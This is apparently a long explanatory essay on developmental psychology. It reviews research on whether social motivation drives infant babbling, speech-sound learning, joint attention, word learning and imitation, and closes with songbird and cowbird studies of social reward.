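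| Adults answer speech-like sounds / cries | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 20% | 20% | 37% | 57% | 88% |
| 50% / 40% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 36% |
| 50% / 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% / 60% | 20% | 14% | 10% | 5% |

The share depends on the difference between the two answer rates rather than on how much the adults respond overall. Adults in the second household answer 42 of the first 100 sounds, compared with 28 in the first household, but the second infant improves much more slowly. The weaker loop in autism would have a similar effect, and a child who started with fewer speech-like sounds would fall further behind.

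The bottom row is a problem for the idea that answers simply reinforce sounds. Western mothers reportedly respond to about 30–50% of babbling but 50–75% of distress. At these rates, the infant in the example would end up mostly crying. Real infants don't, partly because hunger and pain cause crying however adults respond, and comforting removes the cause. Warlaumont and colleagues also counted only spoken replies, and a parent may pick up a crying baby without speaking straight away. A model of the loop therefore has to treat comfort and spoken replies as different rewards.

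In *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017) regard the 2003 experiment as a clear case of operant conditioning, Skinner's learning by reward. They argue that researchers should rule this out before proposing anything more elaborate. But the mothers were told to respond to vocalisations, not just to the better ones. That resembles the third row, where the mix of sounds never changes, so conditioning would explain why the babies vocalised more but not why they produced better syllables.

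The mothers may have unintentionally smiled more warmly at the better sounds. Or a quick response may bring out the best sounds an infant can already make. Goldstein told Science News that eight-month-olds may make complex sounds occasionally but make them regularly when a caregiver encourages them. If so, the smiles did more to draw out better sounds than to reward them, and the experiment is weaker evidence for learning by reward than its reputation suggests.

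### Learning syllables from reward in a simulated mouth

A computer model can learn to produce syllables through reward. In Warlaumont and Finnegan (2016), a network of simulated neurons controls the muscles that open and close a simulated mouth. At first the network's activity is close to random. A speech synthesiser turns the mouth's movements into sound, and another program scores the sound's salience, which is how likely it is to catch a listener's attention. If the sound scores higher than the model's recent ones, the network receives a burst of simulated dopamine, which strengthens connections between neurons that have just fired in sequence.

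The model gradually produced more syllables. Warlaumont and Finnegan also ran control versions that received rewards on another simulation's schedule, a setup similar to Goldstein's control group. These versions did not make the same progress.

The model has no list of syllables and no knowledge of any language. It learns to produce syllables because opening and closing the mouth changes the sound abruptly, and abrupt changes score well. But Warlaumont and Finnegan gave it a working vocal tract that was already producing voice, and the network had to control only the jaw and lips. A real infant also has to coordinate its breathing, larynx and tongue. The researchers also supplied the salience score, a simple version of the circuit that evaluates song in Byrnes's imaginary bird.

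The reward in this model could represent a parent's reaction or the infant's own interest in a striking noise. Clément Moulin-Frier, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and their colleagues have modelled the second possibility more directly. Their simulated infant chooses sounds to aim for, preferring those it is getting better at making, so it can practise without a listener. Either kind of reward could lead an infant to produce *ba*. For the infant to learn a particular language, the speech around it would also have to affect which sounds it aimed for or which ones people answered.

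### Babies who had to win attention

Babbling is an odd habit for a helpless animal, since predators can hear it. Hrdy and Burkart (2020), in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, think it began when human ancestors started to share the care of their young. A chimpanzee mother holds her newborn constantly, so it has little need to call her. Human ancestors had large-brained, slow-growing children at shorter intervals, and Hrdy and Burkart argue that by about two million years ago mothers could not feed them without help from fathers, grandmothers and others.

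That changed what an infant had to do to survive. Its mother's commitment now depended partly on how much help she had, and other carers could choose whether to help. An infant who attracted attention got food and protection, and so learned to repeat whatever had worked. Over many generations, infants who were better at attracting attention and keener to do it survived more often. Natural selection would therefore have favoured an appetite for other people's responses long before language existed.

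Most of the evidence comes from comparing species. Besides humans, marmosets and tamarins are the only primates in which helpers do so much of the carrying and feeding. Their infants also produce long, jumbled streams of adult call fragments that resemble babbling. These calls peak around weaning, when infants most need food from helpers, and adults are more likely to approach an infant that is making them. Young marmosets also develop adult calls faster when their calls are answered more reliably. Among human hunter-gatherers, babbling begins at about the age when people other than the mother start offering babies treats.

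Hrdy and Burkart rightly call their reconstruction "inevitably speculative". Marmosets and tamarins belong to a single subfamily, so they count as roughly one independent case, and nobody can observe how infants behaved two million years ago. Hrdy and Burkart also have to explain why infants now babble mostly to nobody if babbling evolved to win attention. Long and her colleagues offer an answer in a closely related theory of their own, which Locke developed independently. They suggest that babbling evolved as a sign of health. Adults who overhear it can judge that a baby is thriving, so selection could have made infants enjoy vocal play whether or not they were trying to impress anyone.

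The drive is not enough for language in either theory. Marmosets have shared care, babbling infants and parents who answer them, but they have never developed anything like speech. Hrdy and Burkart attribute the difference to the much more powerful brains that human ancestors already had when they faced the same pressures.

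## Do infants need a live partner to learn speech sounds?

Babbling lets infants practice making sounds, but they also have to learn which differences between sounds matter in their language. Kuhl (2007) writes in *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* that the world's languages use about 600 consonants and 200 vowels. Each language groups the ones it uses into about 40 *phonemes*, which distinguish one word from another. In English, *r* and *l* are separate phonemes, so *rake* and *lake* are different words, while in Japanese they belong to the same phoneme.

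Young infants can hear most of these differences, whatever language their families speak. At six months, American and Japanese infants tell *r* from *l* equally well. Over the next few months, the Americans get better at it and the Japanese get worse. Psychologists call this change *perceptual narrowing*, and it affects vowels sooner than consonants. Rivera-Gaxiola, Garcia-Sierra and colleagues (2012), in *Event-Related Potentials to an English/Spanish Syllabic Contrast*, report that experience already influences how infants hear vowels at six to eight months, when they can still distinguish most foreign consonants.

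Japanese adults produce both *r*-like and *l*-like sounds, so their infants hear both, but the infants still learn to treat them as one sound. Hearing two sounds is therefore not enough for an infant to keep telling them apart. The infants must be picking up something about how the sounds are distributed.

### Two minutes of recorded syllables

Infants could find phonemes by tracking roughly how often they hear each pronunciation. Pronunciations cluster around two points where a language has two phonemes, and around a single point where it has one. Kuhl describes a 2002 experiment in which Maye, Werker and Gerken tested this idea on infants of six and eight months. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables from a series of eight that changed gradually from one sound to another. One group heard mostly syllables from near the two ends of the series, and the other heard mostly those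 from the middle. Afterwards, only the first group could tell the two ends apart.

Infants can find words in a similar way. In *happy doggy*, the syllable *py* often follows *hap*, but many different syllables can follow *py*, so an infant who tracks these patterns can guess that a word ends after *py*. Saffran, Aslin and Newport reported in 1996 that infants could do this after a few minutes of listening.

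Nobody talked to these infants or answered them, so statistical learning can evidently happen without a partner. But the recordings were short and simple, whereas in ordinary speech the important sounds are scattered among thousands of others and every speaker pronounces them differently.

### Twelve sessions of Mandarin

In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether infants could learn from natural speech and whether the speaker had to be in the room. They chose American infants from English-only homes who were just over nine months old, an age when narrowing is well under way.

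In the first experiment, 32 infants heard either Mandarin or English, assigned at random, in 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. Groups of one to three infants sat on a blanket about three feet from a native speaker. The speaker read children's books for 10 minutes and played with toys for 15, using child-directed speech, making eye contact and calling the infants by name. Four speakers took turns. Mothers stayed in the room but didn't join in.

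The researchers then tested the infants on two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. A loudspeaker repeated one syllable, and the infants learned that turning their heads when it changed to the other would make a mechanical toy move. The score averaged how often an infant turned when the sound changed and how often it stayed put when the sound didn't. For example, an infant who turned on 60% of the changes and stayed put on 70% of the trials without one would score (60 + 70)/2 = 65%. An infant who guessed would score 50% on average.

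In the second experiment, 32 other infants followed the same schedule with recordings of the same speakers. Half watched the recordings on television, and half heard only the soundtrack. The video kept the book or toy in view and was filmed from an infant's position, so the speakers seemed to look at the viewer.

| Group | Finished / started | Mandarin syllables heard (average) | Attention, from 1 to 5 | Score on the Mandarin sounds |
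|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 / 16 | 33,120 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 / 16 | none | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on video | 15 / 16 | 49,866 | 2.8 | no reliable difference from live English |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 / 16 | 49,866 | 1.5 | no reliable difference from live English |

The gap between the two live groups was large compared with the variation among infants (d is about 1.2, calculated from the published figures). After about five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did not differ reliably from infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. The American infants were tested 2 to 12 days after their last session, and those who waited longer did no worse.

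Both recorded groups scored reliably lower than the live Mandarin group. A lack of examples can't explain this, because each infant in the recorded groups heard roughly 3,500 examples of the two test syllables (about 7% of what they heard), compared with about 2,150 for each infant with live tutors.

The study has weaknesses, though. The groups were small, and the researchers tested only one pair of Mandarin sounds. They assigned infants at random within each experiment but not between the two, so the comparison between live and recorded speech was not randomised. Six of the 16 infants in the live Mandarin group did not finish, compared with 4 of the 32 who got recordings. If the infants who left the live sessions were the fussier ones, their absence may have widened the gap between live and recorded speech. Dropout can't easily explain why the live Mandarin group did better than the live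 English group, because the English group lost nearly as many infants.

### What might open the gate

Kuhl's explanation is *social gating*, the hypothesis that social interaction controls whether infants' speech-learning mechanisms engage. In a University of Washington press release, she said infants could learn from foreign speech "but only if the language is produced by a human". In 2007 she still considered interaction essential for learning natural speech.

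She suggests that a gate would protect infants from "meaningless calculations" about sounds that don't come from people. But the recordings were of people talking, so even a newborn's crude voice detector would have let them through. A gate that excludes television must therefore respond to something besides a voice.

Attention and arousal may be enough to explain the result. The infants with live tutors attended more than those with recordings, and Kuhl recalls that they watched the door before sessions and became excited when the tutor arrived. Attention also matters when infants learn from simple recordings. Kuhl cites a 2006 study by Yoshida and colleagues in which only the 10-month-olds who attended well learned from a two-peaked distribution of sounds.

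The video group was rated more attentive than the sound-only group but learned no more, which seems to count against this explanation. However, observers rated attention by how much the infants looked at the screen, and the sound-only group had no speaker to look at, so their low rating is poor evidence of how well they listened. Both groups may also have paid less attention than the task required.

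A live tutor may also provide better information. Tutors usually looked at the toy or picture they were talking about, and infants tend to follow a speaker's gaze. This could help them pick words out of the stream of speech, and so notice the sounds in those words. The videos contained some of these cues, but gaze is probably harder to follow on a flat screen. A tutor can also time what she says to what the infant is doing, which a recording can do only by chance. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* (Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek, 2024) cites research in 11 countries in which mothers most often replied within two seconds of their child's utterance.

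Finally, the infant's brain might treat a responsive partner as a signal to learn, regardless of how attentive the infant is or how good the information is. This most literal version of a gate predicts that infants would learn little from a recording even if it were as absorbing and informative as a tutor.

The Mandarin experiment can't separate these explanations. Kuhl proposed showing the tutor on television live from another room, so that she could smile and reply at the right moments. If infants learned from that, they would need a tutor who responds to them, but not one in the same room. To rule out attention, researchers would also need a recording that held infants' attention just as well.

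### Glances at the tutor, and another baby

A later experiment repeated the live part of the study with Spanish. After 12 sessions with Spanish-speaking tutors, American infants' brains responded to a Spanish contrast that had produced no clear response before. Conboy, Brooks and colleagues (2015), in *Social Interaction in Infants’ Learning of Second-Language Phonetics*, examined which infants had learned most. They coded 12 minutes of toy play from each of 17 infants and recorded whether the infant looked back and forth between the tutor's face and each new toy in the 30 seconds after the toy appeared. Infants did so with about 55% of the toys. With nearly all the others, they looked only at the toy.

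Infants who shifted their gaze more had stronger brain responses to the Spanish contrast after the sessions (a correlation of 0.54 in size, with a negative sign only because the response is a negative voltage). Ratings of their general attentiveness did not reliably predict the response (0.30). Conboy and colleagues take this as support for the view that social attention plays a special role, which would favour the information account.

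The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 17 infants, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive, and it doesn't differ reliably from 0.54. The correlation between gaze shifting and the brain's response to an English contrast was also 0.30, so the link may not be specific to the new language. Conboy and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish a cause. Perhaps infants who process information quickly both look around more and learn more sounds.

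In 2018, Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl reused the Mandarin videos in more active sessions, comparing infants who took part alone with infants who had another infant beside them. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports that the paired infants' brain responses showed more signs of learning. A second baby can hardly teach Mandarin or point out what a word refers to. Kuhl's explanation is that a social partner increases arousal, which increases learning.

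If she is right, infants don't need the speaker to respond to them, since the paired infants still heard Mandarin from a recording. Some live sessions in the 2003 study also included two or three infants, which complicates its result. But a difference in brain responses doesn't show that the paired infants could use the contrast, as infants in the head-turning test had to.

Brain imaging gives the attention account some further support. In *Infants’ brain responses to social interaction predict future language growth* (2024), Bosseler, Meltzoff and colleagues scanned 21 five-month-olds while an adult talked and responded to them, and while she turned away to talk to another adult. Two right-hemisphere areas involved in attention were more active when she addressed the infant. Infants with more activity in these areas while she addressed them also had larger vocabularies at age two. Their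 activity while she talked to the other adult did not reliably predict vocabulary.

However, the adult used child-directed speech with the infant and ordinary speech with the other adult, so her tone of voice could have caused the difference. Eye contact may matter too. The systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It?* describes an experiment in which six-month-olds' brains responded more strongly to child-directed speech when the speaker looked straight at them. Neither experiment tested whether the infants learned speech sounds. Kuhl is also a co-author of the Spanish, peer and 2024 studies, so support from other laboratories would be especially valuable.

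### Learning without a responsive partner

Infants have reversed other kinds of perceptual narrowing without a tutor. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites an experiment in which infants of 8 to 10 months regained sensitivity to differences between faces of another race after watching videos daily for three weeks. In another, 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home. The researchers had told the parents, who were nearby, not to draw attention to the music. Speech may work differently, but these findings weaken the argument that infants of this age can't learn any complex patterns from recordings.

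Video calls are an everyday version of the test Kuhl proposed, though the evidence here concerns toddlers learning words. Toddlers have learned words from an adult on a video call in some experiments, but *Let's Chat* reports that an on-screen adult's responsiveness was not enough for toddlers to learn words from video. It also notes that an adult sitting beside the child influences whether the child treats what happens on screen as social, so a companion in the room may again matter.

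Toddlers can learn words from speech that isn't addressed to them. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers watched a speaker name an object, either in person or on video. They were more likely to learn the word when she addressed another adult than when she addressed them. Kaluli children learn to talk even though little speech is addressed to them.

A live partner is therefore not necessary for learning speech sounds, since two minutes of recorded syllables can change which sounds an infant distinguishes. Some autistic children have also reportedly learned whole languages largely from screens. A partner probably helps nine-month-olds a lot in learning from natural speech, although the direct comparison of live and recorded tutors included only 38 infants who heard Mandarin. Nobody has shown that a partner does more than increase attention and arousal,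 and the experiment with pairs of infants suggests that arousal explains at least some of the benefit.

If infants find people exciting and therefore listen harder to them, that drive already selects their input, so the social-motivation hypothesis doesn't need a separate mechanism that restricts learning to social interaction. A sufficiently absorbing machine might then teach speech sounds as well as a person does, but infants had no such machines for most of human history.

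## Do shared attention and imitation teach words?

A one-year-old sits on the kitchen floor, banging a wooden spoon. Behind her, her father takes a metal bowl with holes in it out of a cupboard and says "colander", a word she has never heard. It could name the spoon, the bowl, the holes, the cupboard, or what her father is doing. To learn the word, she has to connect its sound with what it refers to, and being able to tell *r* from *l* doesn't help her do that.

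Suppose an infant is looking at a spoon when her father says "colander". If she assumes that the word names whatever she is looking at, she will think that spoons are called colanders. She will do better if she turns round, sees what her father is looking at and takes the word to name that. According to *Connecting Words to Objects*, a teaching page from I-LABS at the University of Washington, infants can do this by 18 months, but younger ones fail. The method isn't perfect, because parents often but not always look at what they are naming (Brooks and Meltzoff, 2008).

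Repetition helps too. If her father says "colander" tomorrow when the spoon is in a drawer, she can rule out the spoon. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek describe learning from consistent pairings like this as statistical learning. To take the word as a name for the bowl itself, she also needs something like the bias towards whole objects. Joint attention therefore narrows the possible meanings without reducing them to one.

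### Wanting to share and knowing where to look

Two strangers at a bus stop who both watch the same dog are doing what *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* calls parallel looking, which is not joint attention. A baby who points at the dog and then looks back at her mother is doing more, because she seems to be checking that her mother has seen it too.

Joint attention of this kind takes a skill, working out where someone else is looking, and a motive, caring whether they look at the same thing. An infant could have one without the other. She might follow people's eyes only because doing so often leads her to biscuits, or she might badly want to show her mother the dog but not know where her mother is looking.

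Pointing gives the clearest evidence of the motive. In one experiment, when an adult only looked at what 12-month-olds pointed to, or only reacted warmly to the infants themselves, the infants pointed on fewer occasions as the session went on. When they did point, they tended to repeat it, as if the first attempt hadn't worked. They apparently wanted her to look at the thing and share her interest in it with them, since infants who only wanted attention should have been satisfied when she reacted warmly to them.

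Most research linking joint attention to vocabulary has measured children's skill at it rather than their motivation. *Do the Eyes Have It?* notes that these studies mostly rely on where children look and whether they follow another person's gaze. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005), for example, found that infants who followed an adult's gaze at 10 or 11 months had higher language scores at 18 months. The scores were especially high among infants who made a sound while following the gaze. Those infants may have been commenting on what they saw, which would suggest a social motive, but they may just have been more advanced talkers.

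Stallworthy, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language*, tried to measure the motive separately. They studied 741 infants, 515 of whom had an older sibling with autism and so were more likely to be autistic themselves. They chose 23 items from questionnaires that parents had filled in when the infants were 6 and 12 months old, such as whether the baby returned a smile, laughed at peekaboo or tried to make contact. They treated the answers as signs of one underlying trait and estimated how much of it each infant had, correcting for items that worked differently at different ages, in boys and girls, or in families with an autistic child.

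At 12 to 15 months, testers recorded how often the infants tried to direct an adult's attention and how well they followed an adult's cues, and other tests measured their language at 24 months. Infants whose social motivation had grown more between 6 and 12 months directed adults' attention more often, and infants who did this more had better language at 24 months. The level of motivation at 6 or 12 months did not predict any of these measures. Once the analysis included joint attention, growth in motivation had no separate link with language.

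This fits the idea that motivation helps language through joint attention, but the effect is tiny. The standardised coefficient is 0.12 from growth in motivation to directing attention, and 0.18 from directing attention to understanding language. Their product is about 0.02, so an infant whose motivation grew by one standard deviation more than average would be expected to understand language about 0.02 standard deviations better. The path through following an adult's cues comes to about 0.06, but the link from growth in motivation to following cues was not statistically significant. Following cues, which is closer to pure skill, also predicted language more strongly than directing attention did.

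The study is correlational, and Stallworthy and colleagues concede that a parent questionnaire can't separate an infant's wish to engage from the ability to do so. A baby who doesn't wave goodbye may not care that someone is leaving or may not yet know how to wave. The measure is probably too blunt to rule out a large role for the motive, though the study suggests that nobody has yet demonstrated one.

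### Naming what the child already has in mind

The father in the kitchen could have taken an easier approach by noticing the spoon in his daughter's hand and saying "spoon". He would have been following her gaze, so she would not have needed to know how to follow his.

Tomasello and Farrar (1986), in *Joint attention and early language*, tested whether shared attention helps children learn language. They filmed 24 children with their mothers at 15 and 21 months and identified the periods when mother and child were both focused on the same thing. During these periods both of them talked more, the mothers used shorter sentences, and conversations lasted longer. Children whose mothers talked more about objects the child was already attending to had larger vocabularies at 21 months, while children whose mothers more often named objects to redirect their attention had smaller vocabularies. Nothing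 the researchers measured outside these periods was related to the children's language.

The mothers may not have caused the difference. A child who is slow to talk, or who moves quickly between toys, may give a mother more reason to redirect the child's attention. Tomasello and Farrar therefore ran an experiment in which an adult taught new words to ten children aged 17 months. The children learned words better when the adult named things they were already attending to than when the adult used the words to redirect their attention. The experiment shows that the adult's behavior affected the children's learning, at least for a few words in a laboratory, though ten children is a very small group.

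Other studies had similar results. In a diary study of six one-year-olds, Tomasello (1983) found that children whose mothers tended to direct their attention learned fewer names for objects but more social words, so redirection may affect which words a child learns as well as how many. Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998) followed 24 infants from 9 to 15 months of age. The time infants spent in joint engagement with their mothers and how much the mothers' talk followed the infants' focus both predicted the infants' early gestures and words.

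The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial by McGillion and colleagues, who ran a brief programme training caregivers to notice what their infants were interested in and talk about it. Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek report that in poorer families, children of trained caregivers were about four months ahead of the others in vocabulary by 18 months. This large effect had disappeared by 24 months. Following a child's attention can evidently speed up early vocabulary, but children whose parents do less of it seem to catch up, at least in the families studied.

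In all these studies, the adult does much of the work of figuring out what the child has in mind. A child with little interest in what other people are attending to could still benefit, as long as someone took an interest in what she was attending to.

### What infants look at when they play

Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, tested the once-common assumption that infants achieve joint attention mainly by watching people's eyes. They fitted 17 one-year-olds and their parents with head-mounted cameras and eye trackers. Each pair sat at a small table and played for four minutes with unfamiliar toys, three at a time.

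The infants looked at their parent's face only about 12% of the time, while the parents looked at the infant's face 37% of the time. Yet parent and infant looked at the same toy at the same time for about a third of the session, far more than when the researchers matched each infant's record with an unrelated parent's. They coordinated their attention through their hands. One or both of them held a toy 93% of the time, and people look at what they are handling, so an infant who watched her parent's hands usually ended up looking where her parent was looking. A hand touching a toy also shows which toy is meant more clearly than a person's eyes do. Infants led 46% of the longer episodes of joint attention, and parents led the rest.

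A small table covered with toys encourages people to watch hands, which wouldn't help an infant find a bird on a roof. Yu and Smith accept that gaze following matters in other settings. But dressing, eating and playing all involve handling things, and they fill much of a one-year-old's day.

The same laboratory later questioned whether joint attention itself teaches words. When a parent and an infant both look at a cup, the infant's own attention to it might be all that matters. The researchers recorded 26 nine-month-olds and their parents playing with everyday toys. They defined joint attention as both people looking at the same toy for at least half a second, and sustained attention as the infant looking at one toy for at least three seconds without a break. They measured how much of each occurred while the parent was naming the toy.

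How often parents named toys did not predict how many words the infants understood at 12 and 15 months. Joint attention and the infant's sustained attention during naming both did, but when the researchers separated the two, sustained attention within joint attention was the stronger predictor, and joint attention by itself added little. The parent still matters in this account, because other recordings from the laboratory showed that infants kept looking at a toy for longer when the parent looked at it too. *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction* adds that the influence may run in both directions, since an infant's sustained attention during play goes with stronger attention-related brain activity in the caregiver.

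If this is right, the motive to share attention may matter less for early word learning than it seemed. An infant drawn to objects that people handle would look at the right things without caring whether anyone shared her interest. Ullman and colleagues' computer model detected hands with a similarly simple cue.

Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, argue that the laboratory definition of joint attention left out what makes it joint. They coded the same videos of 39 British 12-month-olds and their mothers using two definitions. The first copied the one used in eye-tracking studies. The second required one person to start an exchange, for instance by pointing at or touching a toy, the other to respond, and the first to acknowledge the response. Episodes averaged 3 seconds by the first definition and 29 seconds by the second. Of the 634 times mothers named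 a toy, only 116 occurred during joint attention by both definitions.

Both sets of measures helped predict how many words the children said at 15 months, but the measures of socially coordinated episodes were better predictors. When Sander and colleagues put all the measures into one analysis, only the coordinated ones still predicted the number of words.

The advantage is probably smaller than the main comparison suggests. The statistical model treats each of the 395 words on the parents' checklist as a separate observation, so 39 children supply more than 15,000 data points. These points aren't independent, since a child who says *dog* is much more likely to say *cat*, so the model will understate the uncertainty in its results. In a fairer test, on children the models had not been fitted to, the coordinated definition explained 62% of the variation on average and the gaze definition 57%.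 The longer episodes also allowed brief looks away and required at least three seconds of engagement, which, as the researchers acknowledge, builds in some sustained attention. The comparison therefore can't show that awareness of sharing made the difference.

Experiments with two-year-olds give better evidence that children read intentions when learning words. In one that Sander and colleagues cite, an adult said "Let's find the gazzer" and searched among five objects that had no names. Sometimes she found it immediately, and sometimes she picked up and rejected two others first. Children learned the word in both cases, but a learner who attached words to the next object in view would have chosen the first reject when there was one. The adult's obvious delight may have made the right object the most interesting one, so attention could still explain some of this. Still, children seem to use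 a speaker's intentions by age two, while sustained looking may be enough at nine months.

### Learning words without seeing

Blind children learn to talk even though they can't follow anyone's gaze or see which toy a hand is touching. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson compared parents' reports of the words said by 40 blind infants and young children with norms from thousands of sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though they varied a great deal, and they knew much the same kinds of words as sighted children.

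Blind children even learn words for seeing. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who, when told to "look up", kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands. Sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces up instead. Although she could not follow anyone's gaze, the girl had worked out that *look* meant exploring something with the sense she used for that, which was touch.

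Gaze following is therefore useful but not essential. This evidence counts less against the motive to share attention, because a blind child and her mother can share attention to a toy through touch or sound. Sander and colleagues point out that defining joint attention by gaze would imply that blind people never engage in it. The half-year delay doesn't show how much gaze contributes, because a child who can't see misses most of the objects people name as well as speakers' glances at them.

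### Learning from other people's conversations

Most of the infants in these studies had parents who sat down to play with them and named things. Many children have less of this. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated in 2019 that among the Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, people talk to a child under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. They didn't test the children's language. Casillas, Brown and Levinson made day-long recordings of ten young children in a Tseltal Maya village in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to these children for under four minutes an hour, yet the children began to babble, say words and combine them at about the usual ages.

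Those milestones show that the children were not badly delayed, but they are too coarse to show how many words the children knew. The little speech that people addressed to them also came in bursts, and a few concentrated minutes may teach more than the average amount suggests.

The children could also have learned from conversations around them. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan tested this in 2001 by having two-year-olds watch one adult teach another a new word. Children of two and a half learned it as well as those taught directly. Children who had just turned two did equally well with names for objects, but the results for verbs were less clear. The toddlers in the video experiment described earlier did better when the speaker addressed another adult.

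Studies in homes give less support to the idea that children learn words by overhearing them. Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow studied Yucatec Maya children, who at one year old mostly hear speech between other people. The variety of words that adults addressed to them at 24 months predicted their later vocabulary, but the variety they overheard did not. Weisleder and Fernald found the same contrast in 29 Spanish-speaking families in the United States.

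These results are compatible. In an experiment, a child overhears one short conversation about an object in plain view, with little else to watch. At home, adults talk to one another about money and people who aren't there, so a toddler can't see what most of the words refer to. Some of the correlation in homes may also arise because adults say more to a child who already talks well. So overheard speech can teach words, but an hour of it probably teaches fewer than an hour of speech addressed to the child.

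György Gergely and Gergely Csibra have proposed that infants are born ready to be taught, and that they take eye contact, a special tone of voice or the sound of their name as a sign that a lesson is coming. A child who depended on such signals would have few chances to learn in a Tseltal village. A drive to watch and listen to people, whoever they are talking to, would work both there and in a Californian playroom. Children with this drive would still find speech addressed to them especially useful, even without a separate drive to be taught, because adults tend to talk to a child about things the child can see.

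However, watching can't do everything a social drive might. It can select the speech a child learns from, but to get feedback on the words she tries, she still needs people who respond to her. A few minutes of this an hour may be enough.

### Copying to learn and copying to belong

To learn the word *colander*, a child has to find out what it refers to and how to say it. One-year-olds certainly copy sounds and actions, whether or not newborns can. Copying teaches them local conventions, such as a word's pronunciation, that genes could not specify.

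Infants don't copy everything they see. Gergely, Bekkering and Király reported in 2002 that 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands had been free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and the rest used their hands. Perhaps the infants reasoned that someone with free hands must have had a purpose in using her head. Bekkering later helped develop a simpler explanation. Infants need to put their hands on the table to lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are on the table too.

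Either way, many of the infants used an awkward method to light the lamp when an easy one was available. That makes more sense if they were copying partly to be like someone. Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter tested this social motive by showing five-year-olds a short film in which a group of shapes excluded another shape. These children then copied an adult's actions more closely than children who had seen a film without exclusion, perhaps because the reminder of being left out made them keener to fit in. But five-year-olds have had years to learn that copying pleases people, so the experiment provides little evidence about what infants inherit.

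A wish to be like other people would help children learn words, because most words are arbitrary. Nothing about a bowl with holes makes *colander* a better name than any other, so a child who copied only what she saw a purpose in would have no reason to adopt it. The same wish could explain why children pick up the accent around them even when a rougher pronunciation would still get them what they ask for.

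It is less certain whether early copying leads to a larger vocabulary. Elise Masur followed small groups of infants and found that those who copied more unfamiliar words at 13 months tended to have larger vocabularies later, while copying words they already knew did not predict later vocabulary. This suggests that copying helps infants learn words, but a baby who can repeat an unfamiliar word on first hearing probably also has a good memory for sounds and good control of her mouth, and either would help her learn words even if copying did not.

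Questionnaires have the same problem. Stallworthy and colleagues used copying an adult's sounds and copying simple movements as two of their signs of social motivation, reasoning that both keep an interaction going. But at the same estimated level of motivation, older infants copied sounds more than younger ones, and girls copied movements more than boys. Copying evidently depends on ability as well as desire, and the researchers did not test whether it predicted language separately from the other items.

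Language also affects whom infants choose to copy. Buttelmann and colleagues reported in 2013 that 14-month-olds were more likely to imitate an adult's odd actions after hearing her tell a story in their own language than after hearing her tell one in a foreign language. By that age, infants who have learned a little of how their family's speech sounds can use it to choose whom to imitate, and those people will teach them more of the same language.

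## What do songbirds, monkeys and apes show about social reward?

Most studies of infants show only that social interest and language go together. Animal experiments can show whether one causes the other, though only for songs and calls. Researchers cannot raise a child in silence or switch off its interest in people to see what happens to its speech, but they can come close to doing both with a young bird. They can choose which adults it meets, decide when those adults respond to its singing, and block particular chemicals in its brain during lessons.

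Most of this work uses zebra finches, a species in which only males sing. A young male memorises the song of an adult male, usually his father, starting about 30 days after hatching. He then produces rambling practice song, much like babbling, and gradually brings it closer to what he remembers. By about 90 days his song has settled.

### Why so few species learn their sounds

Most animals are born with their calls. *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms* (Theofanopoulou, Boeckx and Jarvis, 2017) lists the known exceptions, which can imitate sounds: songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds among birds, and humans, bats, whales, dolphins, sea lions and elephants among mammals.

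Syal and Finlay argued in 2011 that motivation largely explains which species are on the list. All vertebrates seem to share a set of connected regions, mostly deep in the brain, called the social behaviour network. *Sensitive Periods, Vasotocin-Family Peptides, and the Evolution and Development of Social Behavior* (Baran, 2017) restates their argument that this network combines the sight, sound and smell of another individual and attaches them to a motive, such as approaching a parent or avoiding a rival. The network also has strong links to the brain's reward system. A new behaviour such as vocal learning can therefore evolve when the circuits for hearing and producing sounds become attached to this network early in life. The young animal then finds it rewarding to listen to its family and be heard by them.

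Evolution could make such a change with few mutations. Chemicals like oxytocin act only where neurons have receptors for them, so a mutation that puts more receptors in one region can alter how a whole circuit responds to company. The review *Integrative neural mechanisms for social communication of learned vocal behavior* reports that the location of these receptors varies among songbird species.

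Syal and Finlay's argument requires that social motivation affect how well an animal learns its sounds, and that it also explain why some species learn them and others don't. Researchers can test the first claim within one species. The second is much harder to test because species differ in so many other ways. Nearly all the experiments below address only the first claim.

### Females that teach without singing

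Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so a young male grows up without his parents. Meredith West and Andrew King found that the females he later lives with influence his song. They housed males from North Carolina with females from Texas, where cowbirds sing a different dialect, and the males' song didn't develop normally. The females couldn't have given them anything to imitate. West told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting West and King 1988*, that she and King found the explanation only when they played their videotapes in slow motion. When a male sang certain songs, the female flicked a wing away from her body, and he would sometimes jump off his perch.

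West and King measured the quality of a song by how often it made females adopt their mating posture. The females lived without males and heard only six songs a day. Songs that had prompted wing strokes drew the mating posture especially often.

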